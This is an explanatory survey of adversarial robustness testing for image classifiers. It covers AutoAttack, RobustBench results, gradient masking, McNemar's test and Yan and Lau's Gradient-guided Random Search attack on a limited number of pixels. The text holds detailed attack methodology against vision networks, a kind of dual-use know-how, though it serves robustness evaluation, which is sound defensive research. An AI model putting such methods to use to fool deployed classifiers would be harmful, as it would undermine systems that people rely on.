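One adversarial input is enough to show that a network isn't robust on an image, so it doesn't matter which attack found it. An ensemble runs several attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them breaks it. The robust accuracy measured with an ensemble can't be higher than with its best attack alone, and it is lower if another attack breaks an image that the best one misses. To save computation, each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break.

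AutoAttack, the best-known ensemble, has four members, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists:

- a version of PGD with an adaptive step size and the cross-entropy loss
- the same method aimed at particular wrong classes, with a rescaled margin as its loss
- FAB, also aimed at particular wrong classes
- Square Attack

Square Attack is the only black-box attack in the ensemble, and it can still succeed when a network masks its gradients. The ensemble's settings are fixed, so people testing their own defence can't choose weak ones.

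In *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of defended networks, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues demonstrate part of AutoAttack on 50 CIFAR-10 images. The network classified 46 of them correctly before the attack. AutoAttack's first attack made it misclassify 19 of these, and a margin-based version of the same attack succeeded on one of the remaining 27. The network still classified 26 of the 50 images (52%) correctly, compared with 58% after plain PGD.

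The leaderboard figure for this network is higher, at 59.53%, even though it comes from the full AutoAttack. The leaderboard uses 10,000 images. With only 50, the standard error is about 7 points, so the choice of images can matter more than the choice of attack.

Shortened versions of AutoAttack give looser bounds. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB and used fewer steps, and its scores were about 0.5% higher than those on the leaderboard. A shortened version is acceptable for comparing networks if it is used on all of them, but the resulting scores shouldn't be compared with leaderboard scores.

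Sparse-AutoAttack applies the same idea to attacks that change at most k pixels. It combines two versions of sparse PGD, which takes gradient steps on both the choice of pixels and their colours, with Sparse-RS, which uses only the network's output scores. Each version of sparse PGD runs for 10,000 steps and uses 30,000 units, and Sparse-RS uses 10,000. Testing an image that survives all three attacks therefore takes 70,000 units, while testing one that the first attack breaks takes at most 30,000.

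### RobustBench in 2026

AutoAttack is still the usual test of robustness. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls it the standard tool of RobustBench, which the paper treats as the reference benchmark. In an early version of the RobustBench leaderboard, given in *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* (2020), the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 was 65.87%. It is now 73.71%, from a network published in 2024. On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, the highest robust accuracy is now 59.68%.

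For their leaderboard, Croce and colleagues accept only defences that have generally nonzero gradients, produce deterministic output, and don't run an optimisation loop for each input. Defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust. Croce and colleagues also accept results from outside attacks and list the lowest known robust accuracy for each network.

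This probably explains a discrepancy at the top of the table. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives an AutoAttack figure of 75.28% for the MeanSparse network, which would put it first. RobustBench lists the same network second, at 73.10%. If a stronger outside attack produced the lower figure, AutoAttack had overestimated the network's robustness by about two percentage points, enough to move it from second place to first.

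Bunzel also measures how much accuracy defended networks lose on unattacked images. The 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255, none newer than 2024, averaged 87.49% accuracy on these images, 12.01 points below the best undefended network and 7.59 points below undefended networks of the same or similar design. The leaderboard's ranking doesn't show this loss.

*FastAT Benchmark* (2026) objects that the leaderboard's entries differ in network design, training budget and use of synthetic data. A high rank may therefore come from a bigger network or more data rather than a better training method. This is a fair criticism of using the leaderboard to compare training methods, but it doesn't affect the robustness figure for any single network.

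*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) makes nearly the opposite complaint, that AutoAttack is too strong. AutoAttack reduced almost every network without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy, so the study used FGSM and PGD to tell them apart. But those networks are that fragile at the chosen ε, and a smaller ε would separate them without giving up the stronger attack.

The more serious worry is that AutoAttack still misses adversarial inputs. Talluri describes an attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended networks. It did so by correcting the imbalance that arises when one part of the loss dominates the gradient. Talluri also cites evidence that TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, can mask gradients at some settings.

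A good score also applies only to the kind of change that was tested. In another study that Talluri reviews, researchers tested 16 networks against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. In the worst case, the networks' accuracy fell below random guessing.

### Checking the attack

An attack's measured success can depend as much on its implementation as on the method. In Cinà and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the PGD variant used in AutoAttack scored 90.9% on their measure of attack quality in one library's implementation and 26% in another's. They attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. Anyone using the weaker implementation would have greatly overestimated a network's robustness.

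A mistake can also make an attack look too strong, for instance by letting it slightly exceed its budget. To guard against this, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* runs the network again on every claimed success and checks that the image is misclassified, differs from the original in at most k pixels and contains only valid values. For a realistic test, the evaluator should also save the image as an ordinary file and reload it, because rounding to 256 brightness levels can undo a tiny perturbation.

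Tuning an attack on the test images inflates its score, because the best of several settings will owe part of its score on those images to chance. The same paper compared nine variants on 500 ImageNet images and tested the best one on 1,000 others. On the two networks used for tuning, its lead over an earlier version persisted on the new images, going from 3.2 to 2.3 points on one network and from 1.8 to 2.8 on the other.

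The results of randomised searches also vary from run to run. Over three random seeds, robust accuracy on the ImageNet networks had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.5 points. On one network, the attack was significantly weaker than sparse-AutoAttack with one seed and matched it with the other two. The average over seeds describes a typical run, while counting an image as broken if any seed breaks it measures a stronger attack, for which the evaluator has to count the computation for every seed.

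Testing a defence may require an attack designed for it. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* summarises a 2019 checklist for evaluators, who should adapt their attacks, use several kinds and check that each has converged. Talluri's example is diffusion purification, which uses an image generator to remove perturbations before classification. Earlier tests used faulty gradients and too few random runs of the generator, and the apparent robustness collapsed once attackers corrected both.

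Adapting attacks by hand takes a lot of expert time, so *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language models can do it. A model receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return the images altered within a given limit. In early experiments, adding the paper describing the defence didn't help, and sometimes made the model's attacks worse.

### Comparing two attacks on the same images

McNemar's test compares two attacks run on the same images. It uses only the images on which exactly one attack succeeds, because the other images don't show which attack is better.

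*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* introduces an attack called Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS) and compares it with sparse-AutoAttack on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images. On one adversarially trained network, 126 images survived sparse-AutoAttack and 92 survived GRS. Their results differed on 64 images, of which GRS alone broke 49 and sparse-AutoAttack alone broke 15.

If the two attacks were equally strong, each disagreement would be like a fair coin toss. The test asks how often 64 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 49 to 15, in either direction:

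p = 2 × [C(64, 0) + C(64, 1) + … + C(64, 15)] / 2^64 ≈ 0.000024,

where C(64, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from 64. A split this uneven would happen by chance about once in 41,000 times, so GRS is almost certainly the stronger attack on this network.

Treating the two results as coming from separate sets of images would give p ≈ 0.018, which is much weaker evidence. The lead of 34 images also isn't enough to judge the result. If two attacks disagreed on 1,064 images, with one succeeding on 549 and the other on 515, the lead would be the same but p would be about 0.31.

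With five disagreements or fewer, the test can't reach the usual threshold of 0.05, because even a split of five to zero gives p = 0.0625. Testing many networks makes false positives more likely. About one of the paper's 18 main comparisons would be significant at that threshold by chance alone, but GRS was significantly stronger in eight.

McNemar's test needs results for each image, and many papers publish only totals. BaB-Attack broke 32 of the hard instances on MNIST model B, and the full MIP broke 20. If BaB-Attack broke all 20 of those and 12 more, p is about 0.0005. If the two attacks broke entirely different images, p is about 0.13. On CIFAR-10 model F, where the totals were 26 and 9, p is at most 0.006 however much the successes overlap. BaB-Attack's lead is therefore convincing on model F, but the totals aren't enough to tell whether its lead on model B is statistically significant.

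## Local search compared with gradient attacks

Designers of local searches give different reasons for not relying on the gradient. Andriushchenko and colleagues built Square Attack so that masked gradients would not affect it. Wang and colleagues argue that gradient attacks get trapped in local minima and that GreedyPixel avoids them. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (November 2026), Hon Ming Yan and Chun Pong Lau point out that a gradient describes the effect of small changes, while an attack on a few pixels makes large ones. Each argument holds for some networks and perturbation sets but not others, and the one about large changes has the best evidence.

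### Proposing and accepting

Most of the image attacks in earlier sections fit Yan and Lau's description of a local search as a proposal rule plus an acceptance rule:

| Attack | Proposal | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | one step along the sign of the gradient | always |
| Adaptive PGD | the same, with momentum | always, but it sometimes goes back |
| Sparse PGD | gradient steps on the choice of pixels and their colours | always |
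| GreedyPixel | the best of eight colours for the next pixel on a list | only if the margin falls |
| Square Attack | a random square | only if the margin falls |
| Sparse-RS | a random swap of changed pixels | only if the margin falls |
| GRS | a random swap, weighted by the gradient | only if the margin falls |

A gradient attack would need almost no extra computation to check whether each step improved its objective, because it must compute the network's output before it can compute the next gradient. PGD skips this check because a small step along a correct gradient nearly always improves the objective.

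The adaptive PGD of Croce and Hein partly resembles local search, because it can in effect reject a whole series of steps at once. It starts with a step size of 2ε and checks progress at set points in the run. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best image so far.

### Masked gradients

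Ordinary gradient attacks fail on some networks. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) attacked networks that read marked ballots. Without a limit on how much each pixel can change, any attack should reduce robust accuracy to zero, since it can replace the whole image. On a 20-layer ResNet, no multi-step gradient attack using the cross-entropy loss reached zero, and one left robust accuracy at 16% on one version of the network. Single-step FGSM did reach zero on another version, and a single-step attack outperforming multi-step attacks is a standard symptom of gradient masking.

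*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) found a similar exception among kernel machines, which classify an input by comparing it with training examples. SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from the scores of random nearby points, was weaker than PGD on every type of model except one. The paper concludes that this type masks its gradients.

An evaluator who finds masked gradients can still use gradient attacks. The ballot study kept adaptive PGD and refined it. Croce and Hein fixed the rounding problem by changing the loss to divide the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. If the scores are 4.1 for the true class, 3.6 for the runner-up and 1.6 for the next, the margin is 0.5 and the rescaled margin is 0.5 / 2.5 = 0.2. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves the rescaled margin at 0.2, so large scores alone can't mask the gradient.

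Local search can also fail where gradient attacks succeed. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* ran AutoAttack on a face classifier trained with MID, a method meant to protect the privacy of training data. With changes of up to 0.031, both versions of adaptive PGD left a robust accuracy of 0.9%, while Square Attack left 88.8%. Without MID, Square Attack left only 0.2%. Noisy or nearly constant scores could cause such a failure. An evaluator who used only Square Attack would have wrongly judged the network trained with MID to be robust.

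### Local minima

GreedyPixel can also get stuck in local minima, as in the three-pixel trap, although Wang and colleagues expect it to avoid them because it tests every colour at each pixel.

The theory for random search does not guarantee escape from local minima either. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, when a random search on a smooth loss keeps only improvements, the smallest expected gradient norm over T steps is at most a constant divided by √T. This bound shows that the gradient gets close to zero, which also happens near a local minimum. Ordinary gradient descent has the same kind of guarantee. One of the theorem's conditions does not directly hold for the square-shaped updates used in Square Attack.

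*MemLoss* (2025) tested PGD with more steps and more restarts on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with ε = 8/255. Robust accuracy was 52.23% after 40 steps, 52.13% after 200 and 52.10% after 500, and extra restarts also made little difference. If PGD often stopped at poor minima, restarts from random points should have helped, even if longer runs did not. Better adversarial images may still exist, as in the earlier example with 784 inputs, but more steps or restarts add little.

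Changing the loss helps more. The table gives the average robust accuracies from Croce and Hein's tests on 43 models:

| Attack | Cross-entropy | Margin | Rescaled margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, best standard setting | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| Adaptive PGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

For ordinary PGD, replacing cross-entropy with either form of the margin lowered robust accuracy by more than four points, while adapting the step size lowered it by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Optimising the wrong objective therefore caused much of what looked like PGD getting stuck.

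### When local search estimates the gradient

A small change δ to the input x changes the margin by about g·δ, where g is the gradient and g·δ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Querying the network on x + δ therefore measures the slope in one direction. Estimating the whole gradient this way for a CIFAR-10 image takes 3,073 queries, one for the image itself and one for each of its 3,072 values. A gradient step takes as much computation as three queries.

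A random search doesn't need the whole gradient, since about half of all small random changes lower the margin, but they don't lower it by much. Suppose all 3,072 entries of the gradient are the same size, and call ε times that size one unit. Changing every value by ε in the direction given by the gradient lowers the margin by 3,072 units, while changing each by ε with a random sign typically moves it by about √3,072, or 55 units. Square Attack's tests showed that squares do better than independent random signs, but squares are also random and share this disadvantage.

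Local search is an inefficient way to estimate the gradient only when the changes are small. When a change is large, the query measures its real effect, which may be very different from the linear estimate g·δ.

### The error for a full pixel change

Yan and Lau derive a limit on that difference. Let i be a pixel that the attack has not yet changed, v the proposed change to its colour values, and g the entries of the margin's gradient for that pixel. The change in margin predicted from the gradient is g·v.

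To get the true change, Δm, move the pixel gradually from its old colour to the new one. After a fraction t of the move, the pixel has changed by t·v. Let g(t) be the gradient entries at that point, so that g(0) = g. Adding up the slopes along the way gives

Δm = ∫₀¹ g(t)·v dt,

and subtracting the prediction gives the error:

Δm − g·v = ∫₀¹ (g(t) − g)·v dt.

Now assume that the gradient entries change by at most λ for each unit of distance the pixel moves. After a fraction t, the pixel has moved t|v|, where |v| is the Euclidean length of v. The gradient has therefore changed by at most λt|v|, and multiplying by |v| limits the integrand to λt|v|². This gives

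|Δm − g·v| ≤ λ|v|² ∫₀¹ t dt = λ|v|²/2.

Colour values run from 0 to 1, so none can change by more than 1. With C colour values per pixel, |v|² is at most C and the error is at most λC/2. An ordinary colour image has C = 3, so the error is at most 1.5λ.

If each value can change by only 4/255, the same formula gives 0.00037λ, which is about 4,000 times smaller. The predicted change shrinks by a factor of only 64, so the prediction is much more reliable relative to its size when the changes are small.

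PGD can also split a long move into small steps and recompute the gradient after each. A pixel-limited attack can't do this when it swaps one pixel for another, because halfway through the swap both pixels differ from the original, which would exceed the budget of k changed pixels.

The bound gives a condition under which an attacker can trust the gradient. The largest predicted fall in margin at pixel i comes from moving each colour value to 0 or 1, depending on the sign of its gradient. If this predicted fall is more than λC/2, the move is certain to lower the margin. Otherwise the move may still lower it, but the bound doesn't guarantee this.

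Yan and Lau don't estimate λ. The assumption also holds only within a linear region, because a ReLU network's gradient jumps at the region's edges. The bound therefore explains why predictions might fail but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

### How reliable the gradient is in practice

Yan and Lau compared predicted and true effects at states their searches visited in the first 1,000 steps. They measured rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. They also counted how often the best of the eight extreme colours ranked first by gradient, which would happen 12.5% of the time by chance.

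| Networks | Ranking of pixels to add | Ranking of pixels to remove | Best colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0.00 | 0.14 | 23% |
| CIFAR-10, nine RobustBench networks | 0.11 to 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.44 | 26–36% |
| CIFAR-10, sAT | −0.24 | −0.15 | 13% |
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES | −0.17 | −0.14 | 11% |
| ImageNet, standard | −0.17 | 0.43 | 21% |
| ImageNet, four robust networks | 0.06 to 0.12 | 0.63 to 0.65 | 15–23% |

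The RobustBench networks had training against changes of limited size, while sAT and sTRADES had training against changes to a limited number of pixels.

The gradient is a poor guide to which pixel to add, and on sAT and sTRADES it tends to rank better pixels below worse ones. It is more useful for choosing a colour than its pixel rankings might suggest.

Gradient predictions can be particularly misleading for the highest-ranked pixels. On one robust CIFAR-10 network, the gradient predicted that adding a pixel from the top 0.1% would lower the margin by 0.461 on average, but the margin fell by only 0.072. On a robust ImageNet network with 18 layers, the predicted fall was 0.074, but the margin rose by 0.020. Adding a pixel from the bottom 90% of the ranking raised it by only 0.003, so on that network an attacker who always took the top pixels would do worse than one who mostly ignored the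 ranking.

### Why it matters which steps the attack keeps

An attack with unreliable proposals can still work if it rejects the bad ones. Yan and Lau illustrate this with an image of 1,024 pixels, of which the attacker may change 20. Suppose 50 of the pixels are helpful, but the attacker doesn't know which. Changing a helpful pixel lowers the margin by a fixed amount, and changing any other pixel has no effect. The network misclassifies the image once ten of the changed pixels are helpful.

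If the attack accepts every proposal, its current set of 20 pixels is never better than a random guess. The chance that ten particular pixels are all helpful is at most (50/1,024)^10, or 7.7 × 10^−14. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten pixels from 20, so the chance of success at any step is at most

184,756 × 7.7 × 10^−14 ≈ 1.4 × 10^−8,

or one in 70 million.

Now let the attack swap one random pixel at a time and keep only swaps that lower the margin. If the current set has j helpful pixels, a swap lowers the margin when it removes one of the 20 − j unhelpful ones and adds one of the 50 − j helpful ones still outside the set. There are 1,004 pixels outside, so this happens with probability

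(20 − j)/20 × (50 − j)/1,004.

The search needs about 20 steps on average to find its first helpful pixel and 44 to find its tenth. Finding all ten takes about 300 steps.

The gap is so large because the example is an extreme case. Sparse PGD accepts every step, but it uses the gradient to choose its proposals, and with a good gradient it could be faster than either search in the example. The pixels in the example also don't interact, so greedy acceptance can never get stuck in a local optimum.

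### Gradient-guided Random Search

From the measurements, Yan and Lau draw five rules for using the gradient, which they combine in an attack called Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS):

- Use the sign of the gradient to choose the colour of a new pixel.
- Follow the ranking of pixels to add only loosely.
- Follow the ranking of pixels to remove more closely.
- Don't propose a pixel again until the attack has accepted a move.
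- Let the measured margin alone decide whether to accept.

A run goes as follows:

1. Change k random pixels to random colours, then compute the margin and the gradient.
2. Score each unchanged pixel by the largest fall in margin that the gradient predicts for changing it. Score each changed pixel by the predicted effect of restoring it.
3. Draw some pixels to add and the same number to remove, favouring those with good scores and skipping any on the tabu list.
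4. Set each new pixel's colour values to 0 or 1 according to the gradient, and restore the removed pixels.
5. Compute the new margin and gradient. If the margin is lower, keep the new image and clear the tabu list. If not, go back to the previous image.

The attack repeats steps 2 to 5 until the margin is negative or it reaches its iteration limit. Like Sparse-RS, it swaps many pixels at a time early on and only one or two near the end.

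Step 3 draws each pixel with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the number of standard deviations by which its score exceeds the average. T is 4 for additions and 1 for removals, so a pixel whose score is one standard deviation above average is 1.28 times as likely as an average one to be added, or 2.72 times as likely to be removed.

Even the looser setting can concentrate the search on a few pixels. On the 18-layer ImageNet network, the top 1% of pixels receive 24% of the probability of being added, because a few scores are extremely high. These are the pixels whose predicted effects were misleading, and the tabu list stops the search from proposing them repeatedly.

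Bouchet and Vidal (2025), in *Optimization by Directional Attacks*, used a similar division of labour for a different problem, finding inputs that maximise a function of a network's output. Their method combines a step from a gradient attack with a direct search, which tests points without using derivatives. The attack step was unreliable alone but made the combined method faster than direct search. The method can also halve a step until it improves the result, which is not possible with a full pixel swap.

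### Results with a limited number of pixels

Yan and Lau tested GRS in 18 main settings: 13 CIFAR-10 configurations with a budget of 5, 10 or 20 pixels, and five ImageNet networks with a budget of 50. They compared GRS with two versions of sparse PGD, with Sparse-RS, and with sparse-AutoAttack, the ensemble of all three. Each attack had 10,000 steps or queries per image. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for five of these settings. Lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

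| Network | Pixels | Sparse PGD, projected | Sparse PGD, unprojected | Sparse-RS | Ensemble | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES | 20 | 84.0 | 80.5 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 58.0 |
| CIFAR-10, sAT | 20 | 75.4 | 75.0 | 35.2 | 35.2 | 34.8 |
| CIFAR-10, trained with a limit on the largest change | 20 | 9.4 | 15.7 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-10, trained with a Euclidean limit | 20 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 10.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
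| ImageNet, XCiT | 50 | 30.5 | 33.3 | 40.3 | 28.4 | 26.4 |

Sparse-RS, a random search, was far stronger than the gradient attack on sTRADES and sAT, but the gradient attack was almost ten points better on XCiT, a vision transformer. Sparse-RS beat the better gradient run in ten of the 18 settings and lost in the other eight.

On CIFAR-10, Sparse PGD did better than Sparse-RS when the gradient was better at ranking pixels for removal. Sparse PGD won in the five configurations where the correlation measuring ranking quality was 0.36 or more, and Sparse-RS won in the eight where it was 0.25 or less. This pattern did not hold on ImageNet, where the correlation was at least 0.43 for all five networks, but Sparse-RS still won on two.

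The pixel budget matters there too. Each cell in the next table gives the robust accuracy under the better version of sparse PGD, then under Sparse-RS.

| ImageNet network | 20 pixels | 50 pixels | 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 23.9, 20.0 | 3.7, 5.3 | 0.3, 1.7 |
| Robust ResNet-18 | 14.4, 12.7 | 5.3, 6.5 | 1.3, 4.1 |
| Robust ResNet-50 (Salman) | 27.2, 19.8 | 10.5, 9.5 | 4.5, 5.7 |
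| Robust ResNet-50 (Wong) | 21.4, 17.9 | 10.6, 9.3 | 4.8, 6.8 |
| XCiT | 48.0, 51.2 | 30.5, 40.3 | 15.8, 34.0 |

Random search was stronger than the gradient attack on four of the five networks with 20 pixels, but weaker on all five with 100. A likely reason is that random search has to find good places for five times as many pixels with the same 10,000 queries.

The sAT network behaves quite differently. In a separate test on 1,000 images, raising the budget from 5 to 30 pixels lowered robust accuracy under Sparse-RS from 73.0% to 19.5%, but under the better gradient run it fell only from 80.1% to 72.0%. This looks very much like gradient masking, because the white-box attack barely benefits from six times the budget while the black-box attack breaks most of the images. The gradient here points to the wrong pixels rather than being zero.

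GRS was the most consistent attack. In 17 of the 18 settings, it was at least as strong as the best member of the ensemble, and it was either stronger than the whole ensemble or within one point of it. Across the CIFAR-10 settings, GRS broke 455 images that the ensemble missed, and the ensemble broke 263 that GRS missed, so it is worth running both when resources allow. On XCiT with 50 pixels, the two together lowered robust accuracy to 23.4%, three points below GRS alone.

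GreedyPixel did badly in the same tests, even when it used the target's gradient to order the pixels. It left robust accuracy between 48.2% and 69.4% on the nine RobustBench CIFAR-10 networks. Yan and Lau had cut its list to the top k pixels to keep it within the budget, so it could change those pixels' colours but not switch to other pixels, even if the ones it had offered no good moves.

### Where GRS loses

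The exception among the 18 settings is an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with a Euclidean limit. The ensemble broke 50 images there that GRS missed, and GRS broke 15 that the ensemble missed. Both gradient runs did well on this network, so following the gradient more closely than GRS does probably helps here. An earlier version of GRS still left 5.6% of images unbroken after 23,000 steps, compared with 4.7% for the ensemble.

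GRS also did worse than the ensemble on the standard ResNet-50 with 100 pixels, leaving 0.9% compared with 0.3%. Because it needs gradients, it can't replace Sparse-RS when an attacker has only the network's scores.

### What each part contributes

Yan and Lau removed parts of the attack to see which mattered. When the attack accepted every proposal, the share of images left unbroken rose by 11.5 to 29.2 percentage points on five CIFAR-10 configurations and by 9.1 to 24.0 points on the five ImageNet networks. No other single change had nearly as large an effect.

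These figures overstate how much gradient attacks in general would gain from rejecting bad steps. On one CIFAR-10 network, GRS left 26.1% when it accepted every step, but sparse PGD, which always does so, left 9.4%. GRS proposes loosely guided steps that depend on a later check, which sparse PGD's steps were designed to do without.

The gradient contributes less. In the earlier version of GRS, replacing every use of the gradient with a random choice left 1.3 to 5.9 percentage points more images unbroken. Choosing only the colours at random left 0.9 to 2.5 points more unbroken, and choosing only the pixels at random left 0.5 to 1.3 points more.

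The tabu list changed results by at most 0.4 points on most networks. Without it, however, GRS left 1.1 to 2.0 points more on the three robust ImageNet ResNets and 4.0 points more on sTRADES.

### The cost of GRS

A full GRS run takes 30,000 units of computation per image, while the ensemble takes up to 70,000. On one GPU, GRS took 138 to 166 seconds for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and the ensemble took 527 to 699. All three members of the ensemble ran on every image in that comparison, which they don't normally do, so GRS would usually save less time.

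Some of GRS's lead over Sparse-RS may come from having three times the computation.

Yan and Lau also ran the earlier version of GRS for 23,000 steps, which took almost the same amount of computation as the full ensemble. It was significantly stronger than the ensemble in eight of the 13 CIFAR-10 configurations, level in four and weaker in one. But two runs of 10,000 steps, starting from different random pixels, beat the single long run in nine configurations while using less computation. This is good evidence that the search gets stuck, even with greedy acceptance and a gradient to guide it.

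### An unexplained result

On sTRADES, GRS broke 101 images that Sparse-RS missed, while Sparse-RS broke 33 that GRS missed. The measurements of the gradient don't explain this advantage. The gradient ranks pixels backwards, its choice of colour is no better than chance, and the search accepts gradient-guided proposals less often than Sparse-RS's random ones. On sAT, where the measurements look just as bad, the two attacks did equally well.

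Yan and Lau leave this open. The tabu list can't be the whole explanation, because the earlier version of GRS had none and also reached 58.0%. Without the gradient, that version left 61.8%, so the gradient does help somehow.

The measurements may average over the wrong moves. They cover only the first 1,000 steps, and most proposals at any stage are useless. A gradient that is wrong on average could still identify the few late moves that complete the attack on a difficult image. Measuring only those moves would test this.

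### Small changes to all pixels

Gradient attacks should have the advantage over local search when every pixel may change slightly, and they usually do on networks without gradient masking. Andriushchenko and colleagues reported in 2019 that Square Attack could beat white-box attacks on some standard benchmarks, but the gradient attacks of the time lacked the adaptive step sizes and rescaled loss that Croce and Hein introduced a year later.

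In more recent tests by Wang and colleagues, with a limit of 4/255, adaptive PGD alone succeeded on 16.0%, 13.1% and 20.7% of images for three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. Black-box GreedyPixel's success rates were 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points higher than adaptive PGD's, and AutoAttack's were 0.7 to 1.1 points higher. AutoAttack's gain includes the contributions of all its component attacks, so Square Attack can account for at most about one point of success on these networks.

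More queries don't seem to help much, since a longer run of Square Attack broke only seven of the 3,200 hard instances used to test BaB-Attack.

GreedyPixel can also be slow. When it used the target's own gradient to order the pixels, it took 1.3 seconds per image on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, slightly less than adaptive PGD's 1.7. On ImageNet it took 23.2 seconds on ResNet-50 and 63.4 on a vision transformer, while adaptive PGD took about 2.5 on each. Both attacks succeeded on at least 99.9% of images on all three networks, so the extra time made the changes to the image smaller but barely affected the success rate.

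Local search compares better with gradient attacks when a defence interferes with the gradient. Wang and colleagues also tested one such defence, diffusion purification. AutoAttack succeeded on 21.5% of images, black-box GreedyPixel on 23.4%, and GreedyPixel with the target's gradient on 25.4%. However, the purification step itself probably causes some of the errors counted as successes, because an attack that sent no queries succeeded on 16.2% of images with purification and 8.7% without it.

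Evaluators often use Square Attack to check their gradient attacks. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* tests a network that classifies 86.81% of CIFAR-10 images correctly before any attack. Accuracy fell to 81.81% under Square Attack, 76.63% under the version of AutoAttack for randomised networks, and 76.10% under PGD with 100 steps. According to the paper, this order is a good sign, since masked gradients would make PGD weaker than Square Attack.

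Square Attack coming last is only weak evidence against gradient masking in this network, because the network's output is partly random. Noisy scores make Square Attack less effective, while the PGD test averaged its gradients over several runs of the network. Square Attack could therefore come last even if the gradients were partly masked. A fairer test would also average Square Attack's scores over repeated queries, which would take several times as many queries.
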